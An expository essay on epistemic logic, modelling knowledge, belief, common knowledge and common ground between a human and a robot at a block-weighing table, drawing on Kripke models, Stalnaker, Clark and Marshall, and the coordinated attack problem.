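# Modelling mutual knowledge and common ground between a human and an embodied AI agent with epistemic logic

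## Possible worlds, knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its central idea is that what people know depends on which situations they can rule out. Someone who sees a coin land heads up knows it is heads because they can rule out tails. G.H. von Wright started the modern subject in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its possible-worlds interpretation in 1962, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Computer scientists and economists have since developed it alongside philosophers. Some roboticists now use it because a machine that works beside a person must track what the person knows as well as where the objects are.

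A human, h, and a robot, r, are at a table with some coloured blocks and a balance scale, trying to find out what the blocks weigh. The human puts a block on each pan and the pans come level. Telling her the result would waste her time if she watched the pans settle, but she needs to hear it if she was looking at her laptop. The blocks and the scale are the same in both cases, so the robot has to judge what she has seen before it speaks.

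Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe the same choice in an office. A robot that knows where a missing object went would be rude to keep quiet while an employee searches for it, but it would be very annoying if it kept telling people the location of things they can already find. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that speaks when it shouldn't. A woman asks it to help find her glasses and then finds them herself, and the robot announces that they are in her hands. The robot is right about the location but has missed that she already knows it, because she picked the glasses up.

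The blocks and the scale come from the Weights Task, an experiment in which groups of three people learn the weight of one block and work out the weights of four others. Zhu, VanderHoeven and colleagues (2024) use it in *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multimodal HCI* to study what a machine would need to follow such a group. They assume that an embodied agent, an AI system with a physical or virtual body in the space it shares with people, has perception (sensors, and software that interprets their output), action (effectors and planning) and belief. They model belief with a logic that has a static part, described first, and rules for updating beliefs.

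### Worlds and relations

A possible world is one way the situation could be, specified completely for the facts the modeller has chosen to include. Zhu and colleagues let each of the five blocks weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams, which gives 3,125 worlds. Telling the group that the red block weighs 10 grams leaves 625. Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* that in the true world the red and blue blocks weigh 10 grams each, the green 20, the purple 30 and the yellow 50.

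A Kripke model puts the worlds together with what each agent can tell apart. It is a triple M = (W, R_a, V):

- W is a non-empty set of possible worlds.
- R_a is a relation between worlds, one for each agent a. It links w to v when agent a, in world w, cannot rule out v.
- V assigns to each basic fact the set of worlds where that fact holds.

van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give the standard rules for deciding whether a formula is true at a world. A basic fact is true at w if V puts w in its set. "Not φ", written ¬φ, is true at w if φ is not, and "φ and ψ" is true at w if both are. The rule for knowledge goes beyond the single world:

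K_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v to which R_a links w.

Belief, written B_a φ, follows the same rule as knowledge. In a model that covers both attitudes, each agent has two relations, one for knowledge and one for belief, and the attitudes differ only in the conditions on those relations. Saying that a robot "believes φ" means only that φ holds in every world the robot leaves open.

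Since K_a φ is itself a formula, another operator can go in front of it. K_r K_h φ means that the robot knows that the human knows φ. Dissing and Bolander classify such attitudes by order. A first-order belief is about the physical world, a second-order belief is about someone else's first-order belief, and so on. The formula K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ ("a knows φ or a knows not-φ"), which is important in what follows, means that a knows whether φ is the case, but it does not specify which of the two a knows.

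### The scale and the blocked camera

Let b be the proposition that the scale balances, which is true in this example. The human can see the scale, but a box in front of the robot's camera hides the pans. Each knows what the other can see. We can model this situation with two worlds, one where b is true and one where b is false.

| World | Scale | Worlds h cannot rule out | Worlds r cannot rule out |
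|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | balances: b | w1 | w1 and w2 |
| w2 | tips: ¬b | w2 | w1 and w2 |

The model has W = {w1, w2} and V(b) = {w1}. R_h contains only the pairs (w1, w1) and (w2, w2), while R_r contains all four possible pairs. Together, these definitions determine who knows what at the actual world.

K_h b is true. From w1 the human's relation leads only to w1, and the scale balances there.

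K_r b is false at w1 because the robot's relation leads from w1 to w2, where the scale tips. K_r ¬b is also false at w1, because the relation leads from w1 to itself, and the scale balances there. The robot therefore does not know whether the scale balances.

The formula K_r(K_h b ∨ K_h ¬b) is true because the part in brackets holds at both w1 and w2. The human knows b at w1 and ¬b at w2, so at either world she knows whether the scale balances. K_r K_h b is false because she knows ¬b at w2. The robot therefore knows that she has the answer without knowing what it is, which is enough for it to ask her.

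The third-order formula K_h K_r(K_h b ∨ K_h ¬b) is true at w1, because the human's relation leads from w1 only to w1, where K_r(K_h b ∨ K_h ¬b) holds. She knows that the robot knows that she knows whether the scale balances, so the robot's question should not surprise her. The third-order formula also holds at w2, and it stays true however many more K_h and K_r operators are added in front. Logicians call this condition common knowledge.

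Bolander and colleagues' version of the glasses story has the same structure, but the human and the robot swap roles. The glasses are in one of two boxes, and the robot looks into the first while the human watches but cannot see inside. Afterwards she still does not know where the glasses are, but she knows that the robot does.

So far we have assumed that the robot knows where the human was looking, which was in doubt at the start. If, for all the robot knows, she was reading her laptop, the model needs two more worlds: w3, where the scale balances and she did not look, and w4, where it tips and she did not look. In each of these she cannot rule out the other. The robot cannot rule out any of the four. She did look, so w1 is still the actual world and K_h b is still true, but K_r(K_h b ∨ K_h ¬b) is now false, because at w3 she does not know whether the scale balances.

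The worlds w1 and w3 have the same facts about the scale and differ only in what she knows. Models with several agents often need such duplicates. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is running late for an interview with Alice and leaves a message asking a friend to warn her. He cannot tell whether the warning has reached Alice, so he considers two worlds possible. He arrives at the same time in both, but Alice knows he is late in only one of them. No fixed number of worlds is enough for all such cases because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for any finite size, some higher-order formula needs a larger model.

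### Why knowledge is true and belief may not be

Both relations in the scale model are equivalence relations. Every world is linked to itself, links run both ways, and two links in a row imply a direct one. Such a relation sorts the worlds into groups that the agent cannot tell apart. The logic of these models has the name S5, and in words its principles for knowledge are these:

- What an agent knows is true (principle T).
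- An agent who knows something knows that she knows it (principle 4, or positive introspection).
- An agent who does not know something knows that she does not (principle 5, or negative introspection).

Agents in these models also know everything that follows from what they know, which no person or machine does.

Hardly anyone disputes the first principle, but both introspection principles are disputed, and S5 fits the robot's data structure better than it fits a person. Timothy Williamson rejects positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation, which surely includes reading a balance by eye. Someone can be right, with enough margin to count as knowing, and be unable to tell that she had the margin. Hintikka rejected negative introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls negative introspection natural for the hyper-rational agents of computer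 science and game theory, which have a complete overview of their own information. A robot that stores a finite model can come close to that, since it can check every world it leaves open and find one where φ fails. A person who has never thought about the purple block does not know its weight, but it is odd to say she knows that she does not.

The usual logic for belief is KD45, which keeps both introspection principles but replaces T with the weaker principle D. D requires beliefs to be consistent, so nobody believes both φ and ¬φ. In the model, T requires every world to be linked to itself, so the actual world is always among those the agent considers possible. D requires only that the agent considers some world possible. The actual world need not be one of them, so the agent can have false beliefs.

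A second scene at the table shows it. The camera is clear this time, and human and robot both see the scale balance. She leaves the room. The robot takes a block off, the scale tips, and the actual world is now w2. The robot's belief relation links each world to itself. The human's links w2 to w1, and w1 to itself, because as far as she is concerned nothing has happened. At w2, then:

- B_h b is true, although b is false. She believes that the scale balances.
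- B_r B_h b is true. The robot correctly believes that she believes it.
- B_h B_r b is true. She believes that the robot believes the scale balances, which is a false second-order belief.

Dissing and Bolander arrive at the same two-world structure for the Sally–Anne task, a standard test in developmental psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child watching this has to say where Sally believes the marble is. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind Based on Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) adopts KD45 instead of S5 to allow false beliefs like Sally's. In *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023), a doctor on a rescue team is so absorbed in helping a victim that she does not notice a fire breaking out. The assisting robot correctly believes that she falsely believes there is no fire, which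 gives it a reason to interrupt her.

Many authors use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief in the same model, but this causes a problem when combined with the plausible principle that agents believe whatever they know. Suppose a robot believes that it knows φ but does not know it. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not. These two beliefs contradict each other, which D forbids. Such an agent can therefore never be wrong in thinking that it knows something, whereas any machine that relies on a camera can be. If agents also believe that they know whatever they believe, every belief becomes knowledge. Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four principles (negative introspection, D and the two linking assumptions) prevents this result. Belief is the safer operator for a robot's account of what a person has in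 mind, since it does not commit the robot to her being right.

### The designer's model and the robot's own

Whoever marked w1 as the actual world in the scale example knew that the scale balanced, but the robot did not. This raises the question of whose point of view the model represents.

Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, argues that a modeller can take only three points of view. The modeller may be an outside observer who knows the actual world and everyone's mind (the "perfect external" view, and the usual one in epistemic logic), an outside observer who may be uncertain or mistaken ("imperfect external"), or one of the agents in the scene ("internal"). Aucher gives the example of a coin in a closed box, which Alice secretly looks at while Yann suspects nothing. Alice knows which side is up in the perfect external model, but not in Yann's internal model. *Dynamic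 Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) similarly distinguishes, for planning problems, a system designer who knows the exact initial state and the effect of every action from an agent inside the system who does not.

Aucher also shows how to derive an agent's model from the observer's. The agent's model contains the worlds that the agent considers possible at the actual world, plus every world reachable from those through any agent's relation. In the blocked-camera case, the robot's model contains w1 and w2, with neither marked as actual. Bolander and colleagues use the same step in their planner and call it a "perspective shift". In the second scene, the human's model contains only w1, where the block is still on the pan and the robot agrees with her. The robot missed nothing, so its model matches the designer's.

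A working robot cannot rebuild the designer's model, because that requires the true facts and every agent's internal model, and the robot has only its own. Its B_h b is an estimate of what the human believes. Suppose she glanced back through the doorway as the robot lifted the block, but the face detector missed her. The designer's model now has her believing ¬b, while the robot's still has her believing b, so the robot will tell her something she already saw. In a fire, the opposite mistake of assuming the doctor had looked when she had not would be far worse.

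The robot also cannot find such an error by examining its model more carefully; it needs new observations. In Aucher's internal logic, the formula "if I believe φ, then φ" is valid for the modelling agent, because everything that agent believes is true from its own point of view. A robot can hedge against such errors by keeping more worlds open. In *Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot starts from a set of worlds that the human might consider possible and removes those it has reason to think impossible. An impossible world may remain in the set if it is indistinguishable from the real one.

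Dissing and Bolander's robot, a humanoid called Pepper, keeps one model with a single actual world and updates it whenever its cameras register an action. The agents in the model are the people in the room but not the robot, which makes the robot an imperfect external observer in Aucher's terms. It can work out where one person believes another believes a cube to be, but it has no formula for what either of them believes about the robot. The planner for the missing glasses does include the robot as an agent.

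Dissing and Bolander say that, for the kinds of action their system supports, it can fail a false-belief task only through an error in its perception system. That seems right for a scripted test, since the script fixes what each character believes. But outside such a test, a person can look straight at a scale and misread it, and the robot's model of her beliefs will then be wrong even if its perception system made no error.

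## What it takes for knowledge to be shared

Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had written to them jointly, they could have planned around her visit without first checking that the other had heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) opens with these two cases. Similarly, a robot can correctly work out what a human knows without the two sharing that knowledge. To work together, they also depend on what each can take for granted with the other.

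### Everyone knows, and common knowledge

For a group G, the formula E_G φ ("everyone in G knows φ") means that K_a φ holds for every member a. For the human and the robot, E b means K_h b ∧ K_r b. This is mutual knowledge, and it can hold even if neither of them knows that the other knows b. Some papers, including *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981), use "mutual knowledge" to mean common knowledge instead.

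Applying E repeatedly gives the higher orders. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and E³φ adds another layer. Common knowledge, written C_G φ, requires E^k φ for every k from 1 upwards.

That is an infinite list of conditions, but a Kripke model turns it into a question about paths. E φ holds at w if φ is true at every world one link away, whichever member the link belongs to. E²φ holds if φ is true at every world two links away, again by anyone's links. So:

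C_G φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world reachable from w by a path of one or more links, where each link may belong to any member of G.

In a finite model, a program can find all of these worlds with an ordinary graph search. In the blocked-camera model, the search reaches only w1 and w2, which is why it was common knowledge there that the human had the answer.

A path of one or more links is a single link followed either by nothing or by another such path. This gives the fixed-point form of common knowledge:

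C p ↔ E(p ∧ C p)

A proposition p is common knowledge (C p) exactly when everyone knows both p and C p. This equivalence does not fully define C, because a contradiction in place of C p would also satisfy it. Nobody knows a contradiction, so both sides would be false. C p is the weakest proposition that satisfies the equivalence. Logicians capture this with an induction rule, which *Logics of Common Ground* (Miller, Pfau et al., 2017) states for belief. For knowledge, if φ always implies that everyone knows both ψ and φ, then φ implies C ψ. For example, let φ be "we are both watching the scale and each other" and ψ be "the scale balances". If both parties know φ and ψ whenever φ holds, then φ implies in one step that ψ is common knowledge.

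### Where the path breaks

Suppose someone takes the box away from the camera while the pans are level, and the robot now sees that they are level. It is common knowledge that the human has been watching the scale the whole time. She also saw the person remove the box, but the robot cannot tell whether she noticed. A model of this situation needs six worlds.

| World | Scale | Box | Worlds h cannot rule out | Worlds r cannot rule out |
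|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (actual) | balances | gone, and she noticed | u1 | u1, u2 |
| u2 | balances | gone, but she missed it | u2, u3 | u1, u2 |
| u3 | balances | still there | u2, u3 | u3, u4 |
| u4 | tips | still there | u4, u5 | u3, u4 |
| u5 | tips | gone, but she missed it | u4, u5 | u5, u6 |
| u6 | tips | gone, and she noticed | u6 | u5, u6 |

E b is true at u1, because the scale balances in every world that either of them considers possible. E²b is also true, because she knows that the robot can see the pans, the robot knows that she is watching them, and two links from u1 lead no further than u3, where the scale still balances. But C b is false, because three links lead from u1 to u4, where the scale tips: the robot's from u1 to u2, the human's from u2 to u3, and the robot's from u3 to u4.

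As far as the robot knows, she may have missed the removal of the box. If she did, then as far as she knows, the robot's view may still be blocked, and a robot with a blocked view could not rule out that the scale tips. So K_r K_h K_r b is false. Both know the right answer and know that the other knows it, but if the robot writes the result down without comment, it cannot be sure that she won't wonder how it found out.

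Clark and Marshall built a series of cases like this around a Marx Brothers festival. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy tonight. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Later Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", meaning *Monkey Business*.

If only Ann has read the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. In another version, Bob reads it and circles it in red, and Ann later finds his circle but realises that he can't know she has seen it. Now both know the right film and Ann knows that Bob does, yet he is still likely to think she means *A Day at the Races*. Her knowledge stops at the same order as the robot's. A further version, in which Ann secretly watches Bob find her own pencil mark, supplies the knowledge missing at that order but not at the next, and the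 version after that requires a mirror.

Each step in the series follows the same pattern. Whatever Ann has made sure of, Bob needs the matching assurance about her, and she then needs to know that he has it. No finite order of knowledge therefore guarantees that he will pick out the right film. Yet people successfully refer to things in a second or two, and Clark and Marshall call this conflict the mutual knowledge paradox.

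### Common belief can be false

Replacing knowledge with belief throughout gives common belief, CB_G φ, which means that everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The path definition carries over, but it now matters whether a path may have no links, which made no difference for knowledge.

The transitive closure of the agents' relations joins world w to world v when a chain of one or more links leads from w to v. The reflexive-transitive closure, marked with a star, also joins every world to itself. This makes no difference for knowledge, because knowledge relations already link each world to itself. Belief relations may not. If common belief were defined with the reflexive-transitive closure, a group could commonly believe φ only if φ were true in the actual world, so no group could have a false common belief.

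Suppose the scale tips slightly, but the human and the robot both take it to be level, in plain view of each other. Let x be the actual world, where the scale tips, and y the world where it balances. Both agents' relations link x to y, and y to itself. Every path of one or more links from x ends at y, so CB b is correctly true at x although b is false there. The star also counts the path of no links, which ends at x, so it makes CB b false even though each agent believes b, each believes that the other does, and so on at every order.

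Zhu and colleagues write their definition of common belief with the star. They need only change it to a plus sign, which conventionally marks the transitive closure. Under the definition as written, a group that had confidently agreed on the wrong weight for the purple block would have no common belief about that weight, so a system built to help the group would miss the case in which it could be most useful. The star also appears in their definition of shared perceptual evidence, which they mean to be fallible. Miller and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the iterations at k = 1. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, specifies the transitive closure and points out that common beliefs may be false, but his definition allows this only if the sequence of worlds has to contain at least one link.

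The believers themselves cannot tell the difference, since in every group, as Stalnaker notes, it is common belief that whatever is common belief is true. Common belief also lacks negative introspection, even when each individual's beliefs have it. Alice may realise that φ is not common belief and yet think that Bob mistakenly takes it to be, in which case it is not common belief that φ is not common belief.

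On Stalnaker's simplest account, a speaker presupposes what she believes to be common belief. For the robot, this is B_r CB b. The robot can be wrong, because the human may not believe CB b. But if every member of the group believes CB b, then b is common belief. This is because CB b includes each member's own belief in b, so each member who believes CB b believes that she believes b. An agent with consistent beliefs and full introspection who believes that she believes b does believe b. So everyone believes both b and CB b, which by the fixed-point form is CB b.

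### What people go on instead of the infinite list

One answer to the paradox is that people check the first few orders and stop. Clark and Marshall think this is possible but unlikely to be the normal method, because iterated statements about who knows what are very hard to follow, especially beyond the fourth order. In one study they cite, no more than half of twelve-year-olds could handle "A knows that B knows", yet children of six to eight already seem to use phrases like "the red one" properly much of the time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four orders require 30 statements for two people, 120 for three, and more than 11,000 for nine tourists and a guide.

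The better answer comes from two philosophers, David Lewis and Stephen Schiffer, who both saw that a single state of affairs could support the whole infinite list. Lewis needed common knowledge in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people coordinate, for example by always meeting at the same spot in New York. Schiffer needed it in *Meaning* (1972) to repair Paul Grice's analysis of what a speaker means.

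In an example Clark and Marshall adapt from Schiffer, Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann knows that there is a candle. She assumes that Bob is rational and is attending to the candle at the same time as she is, so she concludes that he knows it is there too. A rational Bob will conclude the same about her, so she also knows that he knows that she knows. She could repeat this reasoning for any further level, so she doesn't need to work through each one.

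Lewis's version is more general. A fact p is common knowledge in a group if some basis, such as the scene with the candle, meets three conditions:

- Everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds.
- The basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds.
- The basis indicates to everyone that p.

Strictly, these conditions give people reasons to believe, and someone may have a reason to believe something without believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later conceded that "common knowledge" was the wrong name for what he had described. The account is easier to defend when it concerns reasons, because two people can have reasons at every order while forming beliefs at only the first few.

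Schiffer held that people do have the knowledge but that most of it is implicit, in the way that an Oxford don knows, without ever having considered it, that his maternal grandmother was never married to Mussolini. The encyclopedia replies convincingly that the don would agree at once if asked, whereas nobody would readily agree to a statement of the seventy-sixth order.

A machine can use Lewis's shortcut directly. Miller and colleagues note that an agent that observes something together with others can store the single sentence CB φ and use it to answer any query about nested beliefs. Deciding when the agent may store that sentence is the hard part. Clark and Marshall sort the possible grounds into four kinds, each with its own assumptions. The examples in the last column come from the weighing task.

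| Ground | What each party must assume | At the table |
|---|---|---|
| Community membership | both belong to the community, and everyone in it knows the fact | level pans mean equal weights |
| Physical co-presence | both attend at the same time, and both are rational | the scale they are both looking at |
| Linguistic co-presence | the same, and the hearer understands what the speaker mentioned | a block that one of them has just described |
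| Indirect co-presence | the assumptions for whatever is present, and a known association with it | the weight of the block on the pan |

If the thing is not yet in focus, they must also assume that the other can locate it, and if it is no longer present, that the other can recall it. The weaker the evidence, the more they must rely on assumptions. Physical co-presence is the strongest ground because the assumptions it requires are nearly trivial between two people. For example, Ann would rarely have reason to suspect that Bob was hypnotised or very nearsighted.

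They are not trivial with a robot. The human can see where the camera points but not whether the software has recognised the scale, and she may not know whether the robot draws conclusions about what she has seen. Joint seeing therefore needs separate treatment. Community membership is also a weak basis for common ground. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, chatbots have no life history and belong to no profession or town, so a physicist talking to one will wonder whether she can speak as she would to a colleague. The chatbot may well know the physics, but it has no job from which she could infer this, as she could with a colleague. A robot that was present at the weighings does at least share that experience with the human.

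People do not always consult what they share. In the eye-tracking experiments of *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, listeners following instructions to move objects considered objects that the speaker could not see, and had to use mutual knowledge to correct themselves. So if a robot asks a person for "the small block" and she first glances at a block hidden from the robot's camera, the robot should not treat that glance as proof that she has misunderstood.

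### Accepting something, and understanding it well enough

Most accounts of human conversation do not require common ground to be knowledge. For example, Fred and Barney may take it as settled between them that Napoleon was Greek, which nobody can know because it is false. They can still believe it, but Stalnaker argues that even requiring belief is sometimes too strong.

Stalnaker defines common ground using the notion of acceptance. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, ignoring for the time being the possibility that it is false. On his general definition, φ is common ground if all members of a group accept φ for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. People can accept a proposition without believing it. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a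 philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because he can tell whom she means and the drink is irrelevant. If Alice also knows about the Perrier, and said "martini" only because she thought Bob believed it was one, the conversation proceeds on an assumption that neither of them believes.

Only the innermost attitude is acceptance, and the rest are beliefs. People can base a successful conversation on a pretence, but each must really have the information that the other is going along with it. Stalnaker observes that even a liar needs his listener to share the information required to interpret the lie.

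Whether the robot should accommodate or correct the human's apparent mistake depends on the purpose of the conversation. If she asks for "the ten-gram block" and the robot has good evidence that the block she means weighs twenty grams, it can work out which block to pass. But they are trying to find out the weights, so the robot should tell her about its evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a contradiction in Stalnaker's later work. In 2014 he allowed that people might mutually believe something that is still not common ground because one of them will not acknowledge it, as when a driver hints at a bribe. But he also counts belief as a kind of acceptance, so whatever people mutually believe should automatically be common ground. The bribe case suggests that acceptance needs to be separate from belief, so that someone can believe something without accepting it.

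Stalnaker describes the state speakers are in once they share something. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how speakers reach that state, through a process called grounding. Saying something is not enough to make it common ground. A speaker has not succeeded in asking a question, for example, until the listener has understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no".

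They divide each contribution into a presentation, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Acceptance applies to the utterance, so the woman accepts the question without accepting that she has a car. The two phases continue until both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The amount of evidence needed varies. A nod may be enough for gossip, while a caller taking down a book's identification number repeats it back.

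Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding rather than assuming success until someone complains. This could lead to a regress, because an "uh huh" is itself an utterance that might need acknowledging. The regress stops because some evidence, such as continued attention or moving on to the appropriate next step, needs no acknowledgement. If the human says "blue on the left" and the robot puts the blue block on the left pan, the action takes the place of a reply. The criterion also means that grounding can succeed without settling every higher-order belief, because partners stop when the remaining doubt no longer matters to what they are doing. Formal models of grounding have to represent these steps as updates to a shared record.

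### Four logics of common ground

Miller and colleagues turned four notions of common ground into formal logics, with human–machine teams in mind. They cite a study of more than 800 hours of human–robot interaction in which giving the robot more autonomy did not increase net productivity, because people spent more effort working out why it behaved as it did. Miller and colleagues also report that they believed they shared a definition of common ground, but discovered while formalising it that they did not.

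Their starting point is common belief as defined above, CB_G φ, with the KD45 logic of belief for each individual.

Collective acceptance adds an operator A_i φ, "i accepts φ", which follows the same rules as belief but has its own relation between worlds. An agent can accept φ while believing ¬φ. Agents are always aware of what they accept and of what they do not. Writing EA_G φ for "everyone in G accepts φ", the definition is:

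CA_G φ ↔ CB_G EA_G φ

Stalnaker's definition also explicitly requires that everyone accept φ. Miller and colleagues prove that this condition is redundant. If everyone believes that everyone accepts φ, then each agent believes that she herself accepts it, and agents who are aware of their own acceptances cannot be wrong about that.

The third notion makes acceptance relative to a context c, which is either an activity or a group:

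CA_c φ ↔ CB_c EA^c φ

Under plain collective acceptance, an agent can accept something that contradicts its own beliefs, but it cannot accept both φ and ¬φ. If acceptance depends on context, the agent can accept φ in one context and ¬φ in another. Miller and colleagues describe an uncrewed search aircraft that reports a region as empty and then, when its operator orders it to explore the region anyway, accepts for planning purposes that the region is not empty. Common belief and plain collective acceptance in a group also hold in every subgroup, but with contexts a subgroup need not inherit what the whole group accepts. For example, a family may accept that taking the same holiday every year is great, while the two children accept between themselves that it isn't.

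Salient common ground combines contexts. Each activity α comes with a list of relevant groups in order of precedence, and the activity itself ranks highest. To find what an agent saliently accepts, start with the worlds compatible with what it accepts in the activity. Then take each group in turn and keep only the worlds that are also compatible with what the agent accepts in that group. If this would leave no worlds at all, skip the group. With ESA^α φ for "everyone in the activity saliently accepts φ", the definition is:

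CG_α φ ↔ CB_α ESA^α φ

In the worked example, an aircraft and its operator have learned on earlier missions that a certain lake bed is dry, and their organisation has a rule that dry areas should be searched. The conclusion that this area should be searched follows only when the two contexts are combined. Then the aircraft detects water and tells the operator. "Not dry" enters the common ground of the mission and overrides what the pair had accepted before. The rule stays in force but no longer applies to the lake.

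| Notion | Definition | Can members disbelieve φ? | Do subgroups inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common belief | CB_G φ | no | yes |
| Collective acceptance | CB_G EA_G φ | yes | yes |
| Context-dependent | CB_c EA^c φ | yes | not always |
| Salient | CB_α ESA^α φ | yes | not always |

All four allow an individual to be wrong about what the group shares. Miller and colleagues contrast this with an earlier logic of acceptance, in which group acceptance is a basic notion and anyone who believes that the group accepts something is automatically right. That logic may suit a committee that has voted, but it would be a poor model for a robot, which needs to be able to represent a misunderstanding.

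Miller and colleagues expect common belief to be enough for many applications, and it is enough for a weighing that the human and the robot have both watched. It is too strict when the human says "let's suppose the purple one is thirty", because the robot then has to reason from that figure with her without recording it as a finding. Context-dependent acceptance fits this case best, because the supposition ends with the activity and the robot can still tell someone else that the weight is unknown. Acceptance also suits a machine because it is a policy of using a proposition as a premise in speech and action, so an engineer can check which premises a planner uses without settling whether the machine believes anything.

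Salient common ground justifies its added complexity when a robot brings standing rules or past experience to a new task, but its rule for conflicts is crude because it skips a conflicting group entirely. Once the lake turns out to be wet, everything else that the aircraft and the operator had accepted as a pair is discarded too, including what the aircraft had learned about how the operator likes to work. A usable system would have to discard only the claims that conflict. The relevant groups and their ranking are also fixed in the model and treated as agreed by everyone, although a person and a new robot may well disagree about both.

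Each of the four definitions begins with the common belief operator (CB), so moving from belief to acceptance does not remove the infinite structure. A human and a robot that cannot reach common belief about anything have no common ground under any of these definitions.

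## Whether a human and a machine can reach common knowledge

There is a well-known argument that a human and a robot can never gain common knowledge, and so can never really act together. It has three premises:

- Acting jointly requires common knowledge of what the two are doing.
- New common knowledge requires an event that is certain to reach both parties.
- Nothing that passes between a person and a robot is certain to reach both. Speech recognisers miss words and gaze detectors miss faces.

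People already carry things with robots and take turns with them, so at least one premise must be false or too strong. A designer needs to know which, because what the robot can assume depends on which premise is rejected or weakened.

Computer scientists first worked out the argument about machines that exchange messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that the difficulty arises because coordination needs common knowledge, which is unattainable in some settings.

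### Two generals and a messenger

Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals camp on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack simultaneously, but a general who attacks alone loses. They start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

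General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together. The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the attack.

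With no messages there can be no joint attack, because B has heard nothing and the generals began without a plan.

Now assume that no attack can happen after k messages have arrived, and suppose that some protocol has the generals attack after k + 1. The sender of the last message to arrive receives nothing afterwards, so he cannot tell whether it arrived. If it had been lost, along with anything sent later, everything would look the same to him and he would still attack. A correct protocol never lets one general attack alone, so the other would attack too, without having received the last message. The generals would then be attacking after only k messages, which contradicts the assumption.

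So under any protocol that never sends one general out alone, neither general ever attacks, even on a night when every message gets through.

Halpern and Moses also explain the result in terms of knowledge. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking". Under a correct protocol, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking, so ψ implies that both know ψ. By the induction rule for common knowledge, ψ then implies C ψ. But each message that arrives adds only one order of knowledge. More generally, where messages can fail, the only facts that become common knowledge are those that would have become so without any messages. For example, if the generals share a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

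The human and the robot face the same problem if each holds one end of a tray of blocks, and the blocks will slide off unless both lift. She says "now", but the robot may not recognise the word. It could beep to confirm, but she may not hear the beep.

The problem remains even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time. Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. They note that a protocol can make it highly probable that the other will attack, given suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive.

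### When every message arrives

Common knowledge can be impossible to reach even if every message arrives. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, connected by a link that delivers each message either immediately or after a fixed delay, say half a second. Both processors know this. R2 sends D2 a message without a timestamp.

R2 can be sure that D2 has the message only half a second after sending it. D2 cannot tell whether the message arrived at once or half a second late, so it must wait half a second after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. Because the message may have arrived late, R2 must wait a full second after sending it to know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has it. Every further "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another half second, so R2 and D2 never reach common knowledge.

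Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge. If the delay were always exactly half a second, common knowledge would arise after half a second. It would also arise if there were a shared clock and R2 timestamped its message. But practical systems always have some uncertainty about timing, and Halpern and Moses prove that common knowledge cannot be gained or lost in such systems. Strictly speaking, this applies to people too, because two listeners never understand a sentence at exactly the same instant.

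Few tasks need such exact timing. If the human and the robot can lift the tray up to a fifth of a second apart without the blocks falling off, they need only what Halpern and Moses call ε-common knowledge. Its definition keeps the fixed-point form of common knowledge but replaces "everyone knows" with "everyone knows at some moment within an interval of length ε". Another variant, timestamped common knowledge, uses "everyone knows at time T on their own clock". Counting "one, two, three, lift" works much the same way, with the count as the clock.

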